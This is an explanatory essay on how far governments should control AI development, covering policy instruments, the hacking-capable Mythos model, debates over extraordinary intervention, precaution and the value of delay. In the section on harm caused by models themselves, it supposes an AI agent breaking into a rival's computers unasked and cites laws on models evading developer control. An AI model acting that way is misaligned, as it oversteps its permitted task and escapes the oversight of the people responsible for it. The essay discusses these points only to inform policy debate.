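# How far governments should control AI development, and whether strong control should be the exception or the norm

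## What governments can do about AI

AI policy is the set of choices governments make about how companies and researchers build, release and use artificial intelligence. A government can pay for research, make developers publish what they know about their products, hold them liable for damage, license them, buy them or ban what they do. It can also leave developers mostly alone and spend its money protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories.

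A case from 2026 illustrates most of these choices. On April 7 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model can outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept the model off the open market. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before someone else built a similar model.

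Outside tests support part of the description. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model also took over a simulated company network from start to finish, a 32-step job that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against a well-protected target. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, pools about fifteen benchmarks and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known flaws. Its advantage at finding new ones is less clear. Companies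 reported far more flaws that spring, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, and the model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data.

In April, Anthropic could decide for itself whether to release its Mythos model. A government could have left that decision to the company, tested the model as Britain did, ordered a delay of some months to give defenders a head start, forbidden the release, or taken over the model and run it itself. It could also have ignored the model and paid to fix security weaknesses at the hospitals and power companies that such a tool might one day help someone attack. By early May, the White House was weighing rules on the release of new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Some security specialists thought the reaction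 was overblown.

### Frontier models, training compute, open weights and dual use

Mythos Preview was a *frontier model* when it appeared, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An unchanged model can be well behind the frontier by the next year as newer models surpass it, so a law about frontier models has to specify how to identify them.

Laws often set thresholds by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over one common legal threshold, 10^25, and well under the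 other, 10^26. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas it can learn what the model can do only by testing it.

A threshold based on training computation is a rough measure of danger. The AI Security Institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each simulated attack and found that its performance was still improving at that limit. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much computing power its user uses to run it, which a training threshold leaves out. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) mentions a proposal to list features such as size and computation in the law without setting numbers for them. Such a law would go out of date more slowly, but developers would find it harder to tell whether it applied to them.

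A model's *weights* are the parameters set by training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model stay on its developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. The developer can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer. A government that wants to keep a model from people who would misuse it must therefore act before the weights are public.

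Governments may not have long to act. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute). In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit strong hacking tools to well-intentioned users.

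*Dual use* means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A criminal with the same list could have attacked Firefox users. Even the ability to build a working attack has a defensive use, because, as Epoch AI points out, a model with that ability can check whether a suspected flaw is real and so spare human experts many false alarms. Restricting a dual-use model therefore also hinders defenders, and how much depends on which of them keep their access.

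### The range of instruments

The mildest thing a government can do about AI is *information and research*, which means finding things out and telling people while leaving them free to act as they choose. The AI Security Institute tracks how fast models are getting better at hacking so that the British government can prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

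*Disclosure* rules require sellers to provide information about their products, such as the ingredients in a packet of biscuits. An AI developer might have to publish its safety tests or report serious accidents to an agency.

*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A driver who causes a crash, for example, pays for the damage to the other car, usually through an insurer. With AI, it can be hard to tell who caused the harm. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how anyone would distinguish a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it, and how insurers would set premiums with so little history to go on.

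A *standard* sets out the requirements a product or process must meet to be safe, and an *audit* is an outside check that a company meets them. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, has long done this for electrical appliances. The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who pays the auditor. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that graded their securities, and many risky mortgage-backed securities received top grades.

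Under *prior approval*, a company cannot sell a product until an authority permits it, which is how most countries treat new medicines. Licensing is one form of prior approval. By contrast, a company that fails an audit may face a fine or bad publicity but still keep selling.

An *emergency order* is a temporary restriction that the executive imposes because of an imminent danger, as when a health officer shuts a restaurant after a food poisoning outbreak. *State ownership* means that the government owns and runs the operation itself, as many towns do with their waterworks.

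*Prohibition* forbids an activity outright, as many countries forbid lead in house paint. Lead is easy to define, but an AI activity may not be. Some American proposals would halt "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. Lorica asks whether a programmer who uses an AI assistant to tidy up a training program would break such a ban.

This order from weak to strong is only approximate, because enforcement can reverse it. A licensing authority that approves every applicant restrains nobody, while a court award in the billions might keep a product off the market permanently. Schiff notes that many policy scholars think monitoring achieves little without rewards or penalties, and adds that a strict regime can be expensive, slow innovation and still fail to protect anyone.

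### When, on whom and by what authority

Governments can act before harm, through approval or prohibition, or after it, through liability. The timing of a measure doesn't determine its severity. A required list of ingredients comes before any harm and costs the maker very little, while a damages award afterward can be ruinous. Some measures both respond to harm and prevent it. An accident report follows one failure and is meant to prevent the next, and a company that expects to pay for damage will take more care in advance. Governments also need not design the checks before release themselves. Schiff sets out the case for letting companies design them, on the grounds that companies know their own systems and a government would struggle to assemble enough expert auditors.

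Policies also differ in who bears the burden. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers and shuts them down. The law could target the developer, by banning the release of such a model without safeguards; the user, by imposing a prison sentence for the break-in; or society at large, by giving hospitals money and deadlines to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that the first approach burdens a company that made a tool, and the tool's honest customers, for what somebody else did with it. The argument for regulating developers is that only a handful of companies build frontier models and governments can find them, whereas the criminal may be anonymous and abroad.

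Finally, a measure can rest on statute or on executive discretion. A statute is a law that sets out its terms in advance and lasts until the legislature changes it, but the legislature can take years to pass it. Executive discretion lets a president, minister or agency decide case by case under powers they already hold. This is much faster, but the next office-holder can undo the decisions just as fast.

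On December 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the floor of the US Senate. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can formally declare one, but Sanders could ask Congress for a law. A law can also give officials discretion. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Congress would debate the power once, and officials would then decide when to use it.

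### Why "more intervention" is ambiguous

Which of two countries intervenes more in AI can depend on whether intervention is measured by restrictions on companies or by government spending. For example, one country might set up a small licensing office that turns down a third of all new models, and spend nothing on hospitals. Another might ask developers only to report accidents, but spend billions on replacing old hospital computers and testing the power grid for weaknesses.

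Political scientists have tried to pull the two measures apart. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, ask how active a state is, and separately whether it aims to control the risks of AI or to promote the technology. The answers give four types:

- An entrepreneurial state is active and promotes AI, by funding research, building infrastructure and buying the results.
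- A regulatory state is active and controls AI, through binding rules that it makes in advance.
- A market-oriented state also wants AI to grow, but mostly stands back and lets private firms lead.
- A self-regulation-promoting state wants the risks under control and leaves industry to write the codes of conduct, perhaps certifying them.

A government can be several of these at once. Djeffal and his co-authors coded 1,829 separate measures in the AI strategies of 22 countries and the European Union, about 80 per strategy. They found that the main divide was between relying on markets and self-regulation and combining promotion with regulation. Active states tended to do both of the latter, which is evidence against treating regulating AI and backing it as opposites. The strategies are statements of intent, though, and they predate the boom in chatbots that began in late 2022.

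The second imaginary country fits none of the four types very well, because fixing a hospital's computers neither promotes nor controls AI. Such spending may still matter a good deal. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and 75 of the flaws had been patched. The company expected more patches to follow, since the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, but some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. A government could pay for more people to do the repairs without restricting any model. Based on its tests, the AI Security Institute gave similar advice, recommending security updates, access controls and full logs, all of which also help against hackers who don't use AI.

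### The main camps

AI policy proposals combine these instruments in different ways. Those who favour a light touch would rely on existing law, sector by sector, which is Lorica's default. President Trump still opposed regulation in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Advocates of resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm from any source, want better evidence about the risks and investment in defences. Kapoor and Narayanan take this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience a core part of a competitive national strategy. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build up their capacity early, before the risks and benefits are unmistakable.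 Others want the law to require disclosure and independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require both and place greater duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI, one of the largest developers, supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Supporters of the House "kill switch" bill want a power to shut models down. Sanders said he "would rather be safe than sorry" in a speech covered by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

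## What makes an intervention extraordinary

A duty to report accidents and the pause that Sanders wants are both government interventions, but most people would call only the pause extraordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a definition of extraordinary measures in May 2026, in a public disagreement with the journalist Derek Thompson about whether AI justifies them.

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) begins with the case for treating AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the car. New technologies often produce bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs while creating others, and do a lot of damage before regulation catches up. AI seemed to fit this pattern. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment was still rising among radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked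 vulnerable. Thompson then asks what would follow if the comparison is wrong, noting that cars never transformed themselves, while many technologists expect AI to begin improving itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this a 60% chance by 2028.

Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, and Kapoor and Narayanan set out his reasoning in their reply for the Knight Institute. Every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to predict from earlier ones. AI's risks are even harder to predict because its abilities are *emergent*, meaning that they appear unplanned as models improve, and even the developers may not know about them in advance. Hacking and biology are the first worrying cases, and other fields could follow quickly. On this reasoning, the government may have to forbid companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

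That last step follows only if ordinary rules would come too late or miss the danger. Some people also doubt that abilities emerge in the way Thompson describes. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cited research suggesting that the apparent jumps come from how researchers score their tests. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady progress can look like a jump. But steady progress can still surprise people. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that advanced hacking skills emerged when companies trained models to be software engineers, and they expect training for biological research to have similar side effects.

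Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people will misuse AI. They expect AI to change employment slowly, because companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, but they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for this. They disagree with Thompson mainly about the remedy. Thompson left his proposals vague, so much of their criticism is of where they think his position would lead.

### The three-part test

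Kapoor and Narayanan treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more of these things it does:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has shown the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

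An extraordinary measure can still be right, but it needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a precautionary measure is more extraordinary if a less restrictive one, such as investing in resilience, would work. This makes the test less neutral than it looks, because someone who thinks resilience would take too long will find a ban less extraordinary than Kapoor and Narayanan do.

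Kapoor and Narayanan grade only a few policies themselves. Six measures fare roughly as follows:

| Measure | Acts before harm is shown? | Restricts people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes | Partly: the maker answers for its own product, but patients have to wait | No |
| Export controls on AI chips | Yes | Yes: chip makers and their honest foreign customers | Partly: a statute allows them, but officials can change the rules without public comment |
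| Voluntary testing before release | Yes, but companies can refuse | Hardly | Partly: a presidential order set it up |
| Yearly safety audit required by statute | Yes | Hardly: the audit covers the developer's own conduct | No |
| Ban on open-weight models | Yes | Yes: developers, researchers and every honest user | Depends on who imposes it |
| Executive order halting a released model | Usually | Yes: all the model's customers | Yes |

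Drug approval is an awkward case. The law keeps a new medicine off the market even when nobody has shown that it harms people, and even patients who would gladly take the risk have to wait. Yet drug approval is routine law, as is the approval of new aeroplanes, which Lawfare has offered as a model for AI.

One explanation is that medicines in general have hurt many people, even if the new one hasn't. The test leaves open whether evidence of harm must concern the particular product or can come from others in its class. For AI, if the class counts, the damage done by earlier hacking tools is already evidence for controlling a model that can hack. Otherwise, there is no evidence of harm from even a very dangerous model until somebody misuses it.

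Chip export controls pose the opposite problem. They do worse on the test than drug approval, yet Kapoor and Narayanan call them "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. Familiarity isn't one of their three criteria. If it counts anyway, any measure becomes less extraordinary the longer it lasts, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that emergency measures tend to become permanent.

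The chip rules also show how hard it is to tell which measures bypass normal lawmaking. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed in the usual way. That statute lets officials change the rules without asking for public comment, as they did in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to Just Security, the same statute was the most likely basis for the order that halted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. But the chip rule was a public document with general performance limits, while the June order was an unpublished letter to one company. An official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A statutory basis is therefore not enough to make a measure ordinary, because it also matters whether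 the government publishes the rule, whether it applies to everyone, and whether anybody else checks the decision.

Testing under the executive order that President Trump signed in early June is voluntary, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways. The order gives the government 30 days to review a model, according to PBS, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press. It thus rejected a proposal from Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, that companies prove models safe before release, as drug makers do. In the spring, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block the model, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI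 Power* notes that the request for reviews followed a public clash over the military use of Anthropic's models, and raises the concern that officials could use reviews to punish companies out of favour.

The test also doesn't measure how strict an intervention is. The yearly audit and drug approval get similar grades, although a drug regulator can keep a product off the market and an auditor usually can't. If Congress passed Sanders's ban on superintelligence after long debate, it would follow the normal lawmaking process but still be one of the most severe restrictions any government has placed on research.

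### When the model itself causes the harm

When Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting toolmakers, they have in mind a criminal who misuses the tool. Suppose instead that a company tells an AI agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent breaks into the rival's computers without anyone asking it to. The developer trained, tested and sold the agent, so it is an obvious candidate for responsibility, much as a carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail. Restricting the developer would then restrict the party that caused the problem.

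Lawmakers have started to write this possibility into statutes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which created the audit duty in the table, defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model does by itself, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition also covers expert help with making weapons, where a human does the harm. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to go beyond disclosure and require outside audits.

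The policy researcher Helen Toner shares many of Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she opposes long-term attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, but says that her argument doesn't cover harm from the models themselves. She is less confident that society could adapt to such harm in time, because people have a lot of experience with criminals getting better tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

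Responsibility will often be shared, because the user may have switched off a safeguard or somebody may have modified an open-weight model after its release. Honest customers also lose access whenever a government withdraws a model. Still, the same ban can mainly burden innocent parties if the government fears crime, but the responsible party if it fears that developers will lose control of their models. Thompson's worry about abilities that even developers don't foresee covers both dangers, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's reply deals mostly with crime.

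### Three senses of "exception"

People who call AI an exception can mean that the technology is exceptional, that the present moment is exceptional, or that the government should have an exceptional legal power. A person can believe any one of these without believing the other two.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier work, argues that the technology itself is abnormal. It predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would overturn most predictions about what AI can't do.

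A moment can be exceptional even if the technology is not. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when the first worms spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and defenders took a while to catch up. The arrival of Mythos may have been a similar moment. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks of private access might have been enough for the defenders of major software. Toner calls such an interval an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer but rejects restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

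An exceptional legal power doesn't require an exceptional technology either. A health officer who shuts a restaurant uses an emergency power over an ordinary business. Anthropic made a similar point about the June order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), where it claimed that other public models could do what had alarmed the government. It had an obvious reason to say this, because it was trying to get its products back on sale.

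People who think the technology is exceptional don't have to support emergency powers either. Winter and Bullock take the prospect of self-improving AI seriously, and they propose preparing governments in advance. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, describes it mostly as ordinary regulation. Chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and both Congress and the president would have to agree.

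Arkoudas argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that even if AI is unlike any other technology, that alone doesn't justify regulating it more heavily. Governments would still need to know what harm a rule would prevent and what its drawbacks would be. Nor does it follow that governments should regulate a normal technology lightly. Aeroplanes are a normal technology by now, and governments regulate them very strictly.

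Thompson argues that an exceptional technology warrants extraordinary rules. This objection applies unless he adds that ordinary rules would be inadequate. Even then, he could ask Congress for a strict law and oppose all emergency powers.

### The escalation argument

Kapoor and Narayanan's main fear is that extraordinary control would keep growing. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. Control over a dangerous AI capability erodes, because other developers soon reproduce it.
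2. A government that wants to keep the capability from attackers must therefore keep extending its control, from closed models to open-weight ones, and from there to online access and published research.
3. More dual-use technologies will follow AI and prompt the same demands.
4. Governments will keep the powers they have gained and use them each time, so the exception becomes permanent.

The evidence for the claim about erosion is good for any fixed level of ability. Toner explains that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once some model has reached a given ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A job that needs a world-class computing centre may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have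 to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The same month, Astral Codex Ten estimated that open-weight models would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

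Erosion is a weaker objection to controls on frontier models. Training one can take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit who assembles that many, though they can't stop somebody from running eight in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Astral Codex Ten replies, in effect, that chips are one. One advanced chip costs about $40,000, and by Plan A's estimate, training a single frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Both sides can be right, because chips limit who can build the next frontier model but hardly limit who can copy the weights of an existing open one. CEPS (2026), a European research institute, notes that Italy banned one AI app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights.

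Whether control must keep growing depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to keep a capability from criminals forever will have to go further and further, but one that wants to give defenders three months to make repairs can stop after that. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say that voluntary testing could give defenders time. They ask anyone who wants more than that to state a limit in advance, including whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release, or stop researchers from moving abroad.

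Some advocates do argue that one restriction requires another. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban models that fail, and that it must therefore restrict open-weight models too. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, described growing support in 2026 for a ban on them, but Axios reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic could gain from one because it sells closed models that compete with free ones.

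The American record of 2026 gives mixed evidence. Less than two weeks after Trump's order ruled out mandatory licensing, the government halted Anthropic's models, but it lifted the restrictions by the end of June. It also loosened its chip controls while adding new requirements to enforce them. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to decide case by case. To qualify, an exporter must have an American laboratory test the chips, keep sales to China below a set share of American sales, and show that the buyer screens its own customers.

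Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain escalation differently. They think governments crack down when they have no prepared response, because a ban is then the only tool available. If a dangerous open-weight model appears and no agency has tested such models before, security officials will easily persuade a president to forbid them. On this view, modest rules adopted early make extreme ones less likely, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan predict nearly the opposite. Both pairs agree that unprepared governments overreact.

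Other dual-use technologies will almost certainly follow AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's own historical examples give conflicting evidence about whether governments would keep their powers. The government eventually rolled back its restrictions on encryption, but the surveillance that expanded after the invention of dynamite lasted. One reader of their newsletter objected that encryption is a poor comparison because it protects individuals from powerful institutions, whereas AI can make those institutions more powerful.

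Astral Codex Ten argues that critics exaggerate how oppressive permanent regulation would be. American law already requires factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines such as Xanax to register and submit to inspections. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs about $14 and few people would call the result a police state. But Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, which the author calls a genuine cost to freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt this part of the plan and drop the parts that spread power more widely.

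Plan A at least meets the demand for limits, and a statute could make them binding. Congress could specify which capabilities justify a delay, cap its length, let the company appeal to a court, and set a date on which the power expires. Anthropic asked for something like this after the June order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute. Officials would then need a new vote to go further, which would make escalation harder but not impossible. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

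Statutory limits also require a legislature that can pass them, and in July Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI bill unlikely in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative, resilience, has the same weakness. They admit that it needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and that the federal government is bad at both. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology who shared their essay, describes the dispute as one big intervention against many little ones. He says that the number of people who would have to cooperate is a problem for resilience but "not the only issue". He doesn't name the others, but time is probably one of them, because vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare than a software patch. A government might need a temporary restriction until its defences were ready.

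## Acting before harm is shown

The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply convincing evidence or lose the argument. American law assigns it differently for different products. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective. For industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency long had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, complains that nobody had basic toxicity data for most of the chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. Manufacturers had little reason to pay for studies that might get their products restricted.

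Nobody fully knows the dangers of a new frontier model. Requiring its developer to prove it safe before release delays customers' access. If the government must instead prove it dangerous in order to block it, customers can use the model immediately but are exposed to any dangers the tests missed.

### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is the view that a serious threat can justify restrictions before the harm is proved. Its best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Principle 15 bars governments from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it does not specify which measures they should take.

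The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin, is much stronger. It covers any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if the threat is neither serious nor irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

There are versions in between. Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a list of four from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

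- *Nonpreclusion*: uncertainty alone is no bar to regulation. Congress could pass a law about AI and biological weapons although nobody has yet carried out such an attack.
- *Margin of safety*: the limit lies below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Developers would have to stop well short of the hacking skill that testers consider dangerous.
- *Best available technology*: anyone whose activity might do substantial harm must use the best safeguards there are, unless they can show that the risk is negligible. Every frontier developer would have to match the best security in the industry.
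- *Prohibition*: the activity may not go ahead at all until its advocates show that the risk is negligible.

Only the last two shift the burden of proof to the developer. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is close to the fourth.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts weak precaution. He thinks governments should act on risks that are far from certain, just as people buy smoke alarms without waiting for a fire. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too, so the principle would forbid both the regulation and the activity being regulated. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also deprives them of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When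 the United States considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic in them.

The objection also applies to AI, because delaying a model like Mythos Preview hinders defenders as well as criminals. Sunstein suspects that strong precaution seems workable only because people look at some risks and miss others. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, so they notice the victims of a new product more easily than the people a delayed product would have saved.

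Sachs replies that this is a caricature. In his version, a serious threat creates a presumption in favour of regulation, which the company can overcome with evidence. Drug approval already works this way without causing paralysis. The law could even let a company overcome the presumption by proving that its product's benefits exceed the costs, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis done by the company instead of the government. The Wingspread statement also requires an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action", so its drafters knew that precautions have drawbacks.

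Sunstein's objection holds against a rule that applies to every risk at once. It is much weaker against a legislature that compares the risks of one kind of product, decides that release is more dangerous than delay, and puts the burden of proof on the makers. But then the comparison justifies the rule, and the precautionary principle adds little. Sachs himself doesn't want strong precaution for every risk a society faces.

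Sunstein (2006) later proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. The first is that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. Keeping a model's weights private for a few months preserves such an option, since the developer can still publish them afterwards but can't take them back once they are public. The second is that where a catastrophe is possible, governments should take special precautions against the worst case.

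The catastrophe principle is harder to use against the precautions it recommends, because most alternatives to a risky activity aren't catastrophic. Some people claim, however, that delaying AI could be catastrophic, for example by letting a hostile country get ahead or by holding up the medicines needed in a pandemic. They would have to show that these dangers are as credible as the ones a delay is meant to prevent.

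### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer starts from the opposite default. In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, he argues that people should be free to try out new technologies unless there is a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

Thierer argues that nobody can foresee the best uses of a new technology, so a government that plans around the worst cases will prevent good uses without ever learning what they were. People learn by trial and error, and they adapt to inventions that frightened them at first. If a product hurts someone, courts and consumer protection agencies can deal with the harm afterwards, which is easier than predicting it. A permit system also tends to favour established companies, which can afford the lawyers. Thierer's main example is the commercial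 internet, which the Clinton administration largely left to private companies in the 1990s, without requiring a licence to open an online bookshop or a search engine.

The internet is a good example for Thierer partly because its early mistakes did little harm. When a bad online bookshop went bankrupt, its customers went elsewhere. Trial and error is a poor method when one error could kill thousands of people, and Thierer accepts precaution for some harms, such as those that are highly probable, immediate and catastrophic. But many people who worry about AI think a catastrophe is improbable and still want to prevent it. A 5% chance of catastrophe is not "highly probable", but few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

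### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for both camps. Early in the life of a technology, society can change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. Once the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but nobody could have predicted smog and sprawling suburbs. By the time these effects were visible, people's homes and jobs depended on the car.

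Thierer worries that early regulators know too little to regulate well, while advocates of precaution worry that late regulators can't do much. Collingridge's own advice on this dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours closed models over open-weight ones, at least until people understand what a new model can do. But closed models can also become hard to withdraw. Once a hospital has rebuilt its records system around one, switching it off may endanger patients.

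In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to acting in advance, mainly because the risks of AI are so hard to establish before people use it. Here they agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. This is a strong objection to detailed rules about particular uses, but a weaker one to a short delay, which may be meant to find out what the risks are.

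### The value of waiting

A made-up example shows when a delay is worthwhile. A government can allow the release of a model now or make the developer wait a year. Releasing it now yields a benefit of 110 if the model is safe and −300 if it is dangerous. Waiting yields 100 if the model is safe, since customers lose a year of use, and 0 if it is dangerous, because the year's testing reveals the danger and the model is never released.

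Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The expected value of each choice is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Release now: 0.95 × 110 + 0.05 × (−300) = 89.5
- Wait a year: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95

Waiting is better, even though the model is very probably safe and releasing it now would do more good than harm on average. Delay reduces the benefit by 10 if the model is safe, but prevents a loss of 300 if it is dangerous. If *p* is the chance of danger, the expected value is 110 − 410*p* for releasing now and 100 − 100*p* for waiting. The two are equal when *p* is 10/310, or about 3.2%, so the government should wait only if the chance of danger is higher than that.

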